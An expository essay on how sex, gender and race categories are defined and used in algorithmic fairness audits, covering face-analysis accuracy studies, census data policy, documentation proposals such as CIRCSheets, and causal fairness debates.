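On 20 January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that defines sex as an unchangeable biological classification, male or female. It requires federal agencies to offer only those two values on forms that ask for sex, and not to ask about gender identity. The Bureau of Justice Statistics then removed the gender identity questions from the crime survey, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention dropped them from health surveys. Researchers can still use the earlier years, but they cannot tell from these surveys whether the gap in violence is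 growing or shrinking.

The Census Bureau's September 2026 proposal for the 2030 census would bar questions on race and sexual orientation. It would allow a question about "biological sex", according to *New US Census Rules May Require Trans Americans to Disclose Birth Sex* (Davis, 2026). The 2020 form asked for each person's sex without defining it, so trans people could decide how to answer.

### Two genders in face analysis

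Face-analysis software guesses attributes such as age and gender from a photograph, and its developers have mostly used the same two gender values as official forms. *The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) reviewed 58 papers on recognising gender automatically. About 95% of them treated gender as having two values, 72% treated it as fixed for life and 60% treated it as purely physical.

Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, tested commercial services from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft. They collected 2,450 Instagram photographs that people had posted with a hashtag for their own gender, 350 for each of seven hashtags. The table gives the average accuracy across the four services.

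| Gender in the person's own hashtag | Photographs | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 350 | 98.3% |
| Man | 350 | 97.6% |
| Trans woman | 350 | 87.3% |
| Trans man | 350 | 70.5% |
| Agender, genderqueer or nonbinary | 1,050 | 0% |

The zero follows from the design. The services could return only two labels, so better training could not have raised it. The result for trans men is a real difference in accuracy, though those who post under a hashtag may not look like trans men in general. An auditor whose data had only a two-valued gender column would have missed this difference. If one man in 200 in the test data were trans, the measured accuracy for men would fall only from 97.6% to 97.5%.

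These figures describe the services of 2019, and most of the companies have since changed what they sell. Google, which was not in the accuracy test, stopped labelling people as "man" or "woman" in its image service in 2020. IBM left the general face-recognition business that year. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw gender and several other attributes from its face service, and gave existing customers until mid-2023. Amazon kept a binary gender output, but says in its documentation that it describes appearance, not identity, and advises against using it for decisions that affect a person's rights or access to services. Withdrawing the feature protects people better than a warning, because customers can ignore a warning.

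### Recorded sex as an input

Some medical models use the sex column to calculate patients' results. The 2021 race-free equation for kidney function does so because women have less muscle on average and so produce less creatinine. For a 50-year-old with a creatinine level of 1.2 milligrams per decilitre, it gives an estimate of 74 if the patient is recorded as male and 55 if recorded as female. Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease when the estimate stays below 60 for three months, so the recorded sex can determine the diagnosis.

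For a trans man who has taken testosterone for years, neither value is clearly right. Using his sex at birth gives 55, but this may be too low because testosterone tends to increase muscle and therefore creatinine. Sullivan wants the health service to stop changing patients' sex markers, partly because a changed marker can lead to the wrong care or missed screening. That is a good reason to keep sex at birth on file, but the doctor also needs to know about the hormones or order a test that depends less on muscle, such as cystatin C.

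### The case for recorded sex

Recorded sex has practical advantages that no gender identity question can currently match. Nearly every official file includes it, and few people leave it blank. Women and men are both large groups, so an audit of 1,000 applicants has about 500 of each but only around five trans people. The rare-group table shows that careless answers hardly matter when each group is half the population.

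The law often requires binary sex categories. New York City's hiring audits use the two sex categories on the EEO-1 form. In Britain, government guidance has said since May 2026 that employers must base their gender pay gap reports on biological sex, according to *Gender pay gap reporting* (Meyer and Larter, 2026).

Binary gender labels have been enough to expose serious faults in models. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial gender classifiers on faces labelled as female or male and by skin tone. The labels recorded perceived gender and ignored trans people, but the test still found that error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

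A two-valued sex field cannot be used to detect unequal treatment of trans people. If a bank approves 30% of trans applicants and 60% of other applicants, and one in 200 applicants of each sex is trans, the approval rate is 59.85% for both women and men. The sex gap is zero even though the bank approves trans applicants half as often as others.

An audit that compares only women and men can miss discrimination that the law prohibits. Britain's Equality Act protects gender reassignment separately from sex, so a British employer that runs only this comparison has not checked for discrimination based on gender reassignment. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) that firing someone for being transgender is a form of sex discrimination. An employer could therefore pass the audit and still commit sex discrimination by firing workers for being transgender.

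### The risk of asking

Better sex and gender labels would expose the people they describe. Davis reports that critics of the 2030 proposal said trans people would have to disclose their sex at birth to the federal government, lie, or refuse to take part. Lying or refusing would also damage the data.

Even the old question, which offers only male and female, carries some risk for transgender people, because a person's answer can change between censuses. In *The Risk of Linked Census Data to Transgender Youth*, Flaxman and Keyes simulated an attack on published census figures for Texas. The attacker reconstructs individual records from the 2010 and 2020 tables and looks for children at the same address whose recorded sex has changed. The attacker identified 605 trans children when the simulation protected both censuses by swapping some records between areas, as the Census Bureau did in 2010.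 The number fell to 171 when the simulation instead added random error to the 2020 figures, as the bureau did that year. A proposed rule for the 2030 census would forbid such random error.

A bank or hospital can audit a model without attaching gender identity to every customer's file. It could invite a random sample of customers to answer the two-step questions, with a confirmation step, and have an outside auditor match the answers to the model's decisions and then delete the answers. It would need answers from roughly 20,000 customers to find about 100 trans people. That is feasible for a large bank but not for a small clinic, which would have to pool its results with other clinics or rely on a national study of the same model.

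## Arguments for keeping, refining, replacing or dropping official categories

Hardly anyone who has studied official race and sex categories thinks they are accurate, but people disagree about what to do with them. Some defend the categories as the best available, others want to document them better or replace them, and others argue that institutions should stop sorting people by race at all.

### Keeping the categories

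Official categories can be useful without being scientific, because people who discriminate don't rely on scientific categories. Benthall and Haynes recount two cases from the 1920s, when American law barred most Asian immigrants from citizenship. In 1922 the Supreme Court turned down Takao Ozawa, a Japanese man, because he was not Caucasian. A year later it turned down Bhagat Singh Thind, an Indian man, because he was not white, even though he counted as Caucasian. The two decisions make no sense as anthropology, but anyone measuring this discrimination would have needed the courts' own category.

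Broad categories still track inequality. Hanna and colleagues cite a study by Howell and Emerson, who compared five ways of measuring race in the United States. Self-identification with one of five groups explained more of the variation in income, housing and health than the alternatives did. This is good evidence for starting with broad groups. It doesn't settle how to classify small groups, because large ones dominate such comparisons.

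A shared list of categories also helps regulators check compliance with the law and compare institutions, as in New York's hiring audits. Andrus and Villeneuve report in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for the race of everyone treated for symptoms, but state and local records often left it out. The missing data hid how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino people were until the records improved.

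Benthall and Haynes object that civil rights law gave new authority to the same categories that governments had used to segregate people, and that each official use makes the categories seem more natural. This harm may be real, but they do not estimate its size, whereas the harm from missing data is sometimes visible within months. A fixed list also hides the people it omits, but this problem is easier to fix because officials can add a category, as they did in 2024 for people of Middle Eastern or North African origin.

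### Treating race as more than an attribute

Hanna and colleagues agree that fairness researchers need to consider race, but they object to treating it as a fixed attribute, like height. They describe race as structural and relational, meaning it depends on how institutions and other people treat someone. For example, a Black applicant's postcode and savings may reflect banks' past refusal to lend in her grandparents' neighbourhood, but a race column does not record such treatment.

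Most fairness formulas ignore the histories of the groups they compare. Under demographic parity, for example, a 10-point gap against white applicants counts as much as one against Black applicants. Hanna and colleagues object to this because the two groups have had very different histories, while people who believe in treating everyone alike approve of it. Better data cannot resolve this disagreement, because it is about what fairness requires.

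Their practical advice is less controversial. Researchers should explain which categories they use and why, collect more than one measure of race if possible, and study how people assign the labels. They should also start from the injustices that affected groups describe. Sometimes an auditor does not need a race column, because the software's data already gives reason enough to distrust it before anyone compares error rates. Hanna and colleagues cite a review of predictive policing in 13 US jurisdictions, which found that in nine of them the software used data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices.

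### Documenting the choice

*Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness* (Mickel, 2024) shows what can go wrong when researchers do not explain their categories. Mickel trained simple models on different parts of the COMPAS data, without race as an input, and tested them on the same defendants.

| Groups in the training data | Accuracy, everyone | False alarms, Black | False alarms, white | False alarms, Hispanic |
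|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 67.8% | 39.7% | 15.2% | 22.8% |
| Black and white | 67.9% | 41.0% | 15.6% | 22.8% |
| Black and Hispanic | 67.4% | 41.6% | 16.9% | 21.1% |
| White and Hispanic | 67.7% | 34.8% | 12.3% | 15.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changes, but the false alarm rate for Black defendants varies by almost 7 points. Several of these training sets fit the description "white and non-white defendants", so if a paper gives no more detail than that, readers can't tell which one was used. The Hispanic results are weaker evidence because the percentages imply that the test included only 57 Hispanic defendants who were not rearrested, so the drop from 22.8% to 15.8% is a difference of four people.

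To make such choices visible, Mickel proposes CIRCSheets, a set of 25 questions that developers answer about their race categories. The questions cover the categories, how people came to be placed in them, the cultural context, people who belong to several groups, and the developers' own backgrounds. A shortened sheet for an invented dataset of 12,000 tenants, used to predict late rent, might look like this:

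| Question, in short | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which categories does the dataset use, and why? | Asian, Black, Hispanic, white and other. The company copied them from an old housing form. |
| Whom might they hide? | Egyptian and Lebanese tenants, whom the form counts as white, and Pacific Islanders, whom it counts as "other". |
| Who decided each person's race? | Tenants chose for 9,000 records. Letting agents guessed for the 3,000 oldest. |
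| How might the labels be wrong? | Agents may have recorded some Hispanic tenants as white, which could hide part of a gap. |
| Where will people use the data? | In Texas. A landlord in Sydney has also asked for the model, but "Black" often refers to Aboriginal people in Australia, and the data include none. |
| What happens to people in several groups? | The form allows one answer, so a Black Dominican tenant may be under either "Black" or "Hispanic". |
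| Who made these choices, and whom did they consult? | Two engineers who grew up in Texas. They did not consult any tenants. |

An auditor who read this sheet would analyse the agents' 3,000 records separately and advise against using the model in Sydney. Without the sheet, she would see one race column with 12,000 entries.

However, documentation cannot recover facts that nobody recorded. When Mickel filled in a sheet for COMPAS, many of the answers were "unclear" or "unknown". The questions also do not require numbers. If they required the share of missing labels and the error rate in a sample checked against people's own answers, an auditor could estimate how far a result might be wrong. Mickel developed the questions in conversation with scholars of race but did not test whether developers who use them choose better categories. Mickel also warns that the questions will do less good if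 people treat them as a box-ticking exercise.

### Who controls the data

More detailed categories require people to reveal more about themselves, which Andrus and Villeneuve warn can harm the groups that an audit is supposed to protect. An organisation may misclassify people, expose them to discrimination, or use their answers for something they did not agree to. For example, the US government built a risk score called PATTERN to guide programmes that help prisoners avoid reoffending. In March 2020 the Bureau of Prisons was ordered to use it to help decide which prisoners to move to home confinement during the pandemic, although its data had not been collected for that purpose.

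Other harms affect whole communities. Users of the dating app Grindr became much less willing to share their HIV status after learning that the app had passed this information to analytics firms. A company that collects race data also usually decides what counts as fair, and may choose a definition that suits it.

Encryption could let a bank calculate approval rates by race without seeing any individual's answer, but the bank would still choose the categories and the fairness measure. Andrus and Villeneuve therefore suggest giving people collective control over their data. In a data cooperative, members pool their data and decide together how others may use it. In a data trust, an independent trustee manages the data for them. Some Indigenous tribes already run their own data collection and have rejected outsiders' rules that define membership by a person's fraction of Native ancestry. Data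 collected by tribes could improve audits of models that affect American Indians, whom official records often misclassify.

The main weakness is that companies have little reason to take part. Andrus and Villeneuve acknowledge that cooperatives and trusts are unlikely to form without outside pressure. They also note that companies avoid collecting race data partly because they could be liable if they found discrimination and had no plan to fix it. A company that cites customer privacy as its reason for not collecting the data may therefore be trying to avoid liability.

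Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences* raises a different objection to collecting more data. Courts use risk scores to help decide whom to detain before trial, so they may hold people because of statistical patterns those people can't control. Most of the debate has been about whether the scores are biased, but whether courts should use them at all may be the bigger question. This objection is a good reason not to treat a successful audit as permission to use a model, but a weaker reason to avoid audits, since evidence of unequal errors can also persuade people to abandon a system.

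### Finding segregated groups without race labels

Benthall and Haynes think developers reinforce racial categories by using them, but that models which ignore race reproduce existing inequality without anyone being able to see it. They draw on a theory that race persists because society assigns people to races and then separates them by neighbourhood, school and job. The separated groups have unequal opportunities, and the resulting inequality makes the categories seem real. Developers could therefore look for the separation directly instead of using racial categories.

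The usual measure of segregation does not help, because it starts with race labels. For two groups, it is

D = ½ × the sum over neighbourhoods of |share of all white residents − share of all Black residents|.

If 80% of a city's white residents and 20% of its Black residents live in the south, and the rest live in the north, D is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. Benthall and Haynes instead propose unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without being given labels to copy:

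1. Record features of each person that are related to race, such as skin colour, social class and national origin, as yes-or-no values.
2. Add up the features of everyone in each neighbourhood, and put the totals on a common scale.
3. Use principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the combination of features that varies most between neighbourhoods.
4. Give each person a score on that combination, and divide people into groups at a cut-off.
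5. Use these groups as the label A in an ordinary fairness method.

They sketch a similar method for social networks, which uses pairs of connected people instead of neighbourhoods.

Suppose a city has two neighbourhoods. In the north, 80% of people have darker skin and 60% have low incomes. In the south, the figures are 20% and 30%. The neighbourhoods differ by 60 percentage points in skin colour and 30 in income, so the method gives skin colour twice the weight of income. A person scores 2 for darker skin and 1 for a low income. With a cut-off of 1.5, one group contains everyone with darker skin, whatever their income.

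In a second city, the neighbourhoods differ by 30 points in skin colour and 60 in income. The weights reverse, so the group now contains everyone with a low income, whatever their skin colour. If a bank there rejected well-off Black applicants but approved well-off white ones, the audit could not show it, because both would be in the same group.

Hanna and colleagues also object that residential segregation may be the wrong guide to unequal treatment in courts, schools or jobs. They argue that race still affects people's lives, so replacing it with a race-like measure evades the problem. People would probably interpret the new groups as races anyway, as many customers of genetic testing companies do with their ancestry results.

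The method also raises legal and practical difficulties. US discrimination law does not recognise groups that an algorithm discovers, so the audit would not establish compliance. But the law does prohibit discrimination by colour and national origin, both of which the method uses, so a bank that set different cut-offs for the new groups could still face a lawsuit. The bank would also have to collect customers' photographs and family origins, which is more intrusive than asking them to tick a box. And if the groups changed whenever people moved house, the bank could not tell whether a gap was growing or the group had changed.

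Benthall and Haynes did not build or test their method. They suggest checking it by comparing its groups with people's recorded races, which would require the labels it was meant to replace. The method seems more promising as an addition to official categories than as a replacement, since it might find segregated groups that no form lists.

### Skin tone and race labels for faces

For image systems, skin tone is a simpler substitute for racial categories. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru sorted faces by skin tone because racial categories are unstable and people within one category can look very different. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin into six types by how it reacts to sunlight. In 2022 Google released a ten-tone scale by the sociologist Ellis Monk, meant to represent a wider range of skin tones.

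Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, provide evidence that race labels for faces are inconsistent. They studied four face datasets with the labels Black, white, Asian and South Asian, merging two Asian categories in one dataset so that the labels matched. They trained a classifier on each dataset to learn how its makers assigned race, then used all four classifiers to label the same faces. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, average agreement was 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for white.

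Khan and Fu also collected photographs of eight ethnic groups, two for each label. Agreement was much lower for some than for others:

| Label suggested by geography | Group with higher agreement | Group with lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Gambian (0.89) | Ethiopian (0.58) |
| White | Icelandic (0.94) | Sardinian (0.49) |
| Asian | Korean (0.96) | Filipino (0.47) |
| South Asian | Bengali (0.70) | Balochi (0.35) |

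They conclude that the datasets encode stereotypes. High agreement on Black faces, for instance, may mean that all four datasets contain a narrow range of them. The samples have only 27 to 49 faces per group, so the exact scores are uncertain.

To check whether the datasets follow different rules, Khan and Fu split each one into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. On average, classifiers from the same dataset agreed with each other 3% to 9% more than classifiers from different datasets did, despite having much less training data. This supports their explanation, but the difference is modest, and it may also arise because classifiers learn a dataset's lighting or image quality. Still, a developer who closes a gap between white and South Asian faces on one dataset can't assume it will stay closed on another.

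Classifying people by skin tone avoids guessing where their ancestors came from, and skin tone is directly relevant to a camera. But a Korean and an Icelandic person may have similar skin tones, so an audit by tone alone could miss that a model works badly for one of them. Hanna and colleagues welcome the move towards skin tone in this field but warn against equating skin tone with race. They are more worried about categories based on facial measurements, which could revive physiognomy, the discredited practice of judging character from faces.

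Measuring skin tone can also reveal discrimination that official categories hide. Benthall and Haynes cite research showing that schools and the criminal justice system treat lighter-skinned Black people better than darker-skinned Black people. But a lender would need photographs to check for this, and seeing applicants' faces could make discrimination easier.

### The Harvard ruling and the colour-blind position

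In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the US Supreme Court ruled against the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, partly because it found their racial categories too imprecise to serve the universities' goals. Chief Justice Roberts called "Asian" overbroad, since a university could make up for a lack of South Asian students by admitting more East Asian ones. He called "Hispanic" arbitrary or undefined, and noted that North Carolina's lawyer could not say how the university classified applicants from the Middle East. In separate opinions, Justice Gorsuch traced the categories to federal officials in the 1970s, and Justice Thomas described race as a social construct.

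Hanna and colleagues could have written much of this criticism. The disagreement comes later in the argument:

| Claim | Colour-blind position | Hanna and colleagues | Benthall and Haynes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People made the categories, and the boundaries are partly arbitrary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Using them can reinforce racial divisions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ignoring race would leave much racial inequality in place | Perhaps, but this does not justify classifying people | Yes | Yes |
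| What institutions should do | Treat people without regard to race | Measure race more carefully | Look for segregated groups instead |

The colour-blind position rests on a moral principle as well as on the faults of the categories. Roberts wrote that "Eliminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it." Under the separate cut-offs in the earlier loan example, a white applicant who scored 620 would be refused a loan that a Black applicant with the same score would get, and more accurate categories would not change that. Congress banned separate cut-offs by race for employment tests in 1991.

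This argument is much stronger against using race in decisions than against recording it for an audit, because an audit does not decide who gets a loan or a university place. The Harvard ruling concerned admissions decisions and did not forbid universities to collect data on race. Someone can therefore oppose separate cut-offs and still support audits. The Trump administration's proposal to stop asking about race in the census goes further than the ruling.

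Critics also dispute the assumption that ignoring race is neutral. *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism* (Watson-Daniels, 2024) draws on the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva, who identifies four ways people make racial inequality seem reasonable. They appeal to equal opportunity without considering who has been excluded, treat segregation as natural, blame a group's culture, or play down the importance of racism. Someone who treats segregation as natural might say that people simply prefer to live near others like themselves, without mentioning the housing policies that kept racial groups apart.

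This helps to explain why a fairness researcher should ask how a gap arose, but it does not refute the colour-blind principle. A person can know the history of housing discrimination and still think it wrong to set different cut-offs by race. Justice Sotomayor answered the principle more directly in her dissent in the Harvard case, where she argued that ignoring race cannot make an unequal society equal. COMPAS is evidence for her claim, since its error rates differed by race even though it did not use race as an input. A defender of colour-blindness could correctly reply that unequal results do not always show unfair treatment, but someone has to measure the results before anyone can investigate their cause.

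### Changing sex or race while holding all else fixed

Causal fairness methods are meant to separate unfair treatment from other causes of a gap between groups. They often compare what happened to a person with what would have happened if only that person's race or sex had been different. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this comparison rests on a mistake about what race and sex are.

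In a well-known case from the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of men who applied for graduate study but only 35% of women. The gap arose because women more often applied to departments that were hard to get into, and it disappeared within departments. Judea Pearl, who developed much of modern causal analysis, draws this as a diagram in which sex affects admission both directly and through the choice of department. He treats the direct effect as intentional discrimination.

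Calculating the two effects separately requires assuming modularity, which means that an analyst can change one arrow in the diagram without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann question this assumption, starting with the example of religion. Believing in the Pope's authority is part of what Catholicism is, rather than an effect of being Catholic. If all Catholics gave up the Pope and Sunday Mass, "Catholic" would mean something else and would affect people's lives differently. In the same way, they argue, the idea that mathematics is a male subject is part of what sex means in our society, so an analyst cannot remove it and leave "sex" unchanged.

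Pearl has answered similar objections by saying that an analyst can reason about a change without being able to make it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that practical difficulty is not the issue. Removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule leaves something that is no longer water and behaves differently.

A made-up university shows where the assumption holds and where it fails. It admits men and women at the same rate within each department.

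| | Science (60 places) | Arts (30 places) | Admitted overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 48 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 54% |
| Women | 12 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 36% |

Sex has no direct effect, and the whole 18-point gap comes from the choice of department. The diagram would predict that 54% of women got in if they had applied to the same departments as men. That prediction is about right for one woman who switches to science. But if women as a group applied as men do, 160 people would compete for the 60 science places and 40 for the 30 arts places, and the university would admit 45% of both sexes.

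Pearl's method can handle this problem if the analyst adds the number of places to the diagram. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection is more fundamental, because it concerns a change that no single arrow represents. If as many women as men applied to science, it would no longer be a male subject, and that could change the advice girls get at school and what admissions staff expect of them.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument does not rule out simpler tests. An auditor can change the sex entry on an application, leave the rest alone and see whether the model's score changes. Similarly, Gera and Pierson could compare how troopers treated the same driver when the troopers recorded the driver's race differently. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one can vary such details for an individual, but deny that the result isolates the effect of the social category. Changing the sex entry tests the response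 to only one signal, so a hiring model that ignores that entry will pass even if it marks down applicants who captained a women's football team.

They do not explain how to decide which features help make up a social group and which are merely associated with it, and this is the weakest part of their case. If every difference between men and women is part of what sex means, almost any gap could count as sex discrimination, but if none is, a university can excuse any gap that arises from applicants' choice of department. They propose drawing diagrams of what makes up a category so that people can argue about this openly, but the diagrams do not settle which features belong.

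Developers can still use causal methods if they limit their conclusions. They should name the signal they changed, such as a first name or an entry on a form, and not call the result "the effect of sex". They should also give reasons for treating a path such as department choice as fair or unfair, and show how the result changes if the reader disagrees. In the example, the unfair gap is zero if department choice is treated as fair and 18 points if it is treated as unfair, and more accurate sex labels would not help anyone choose between the two figures.
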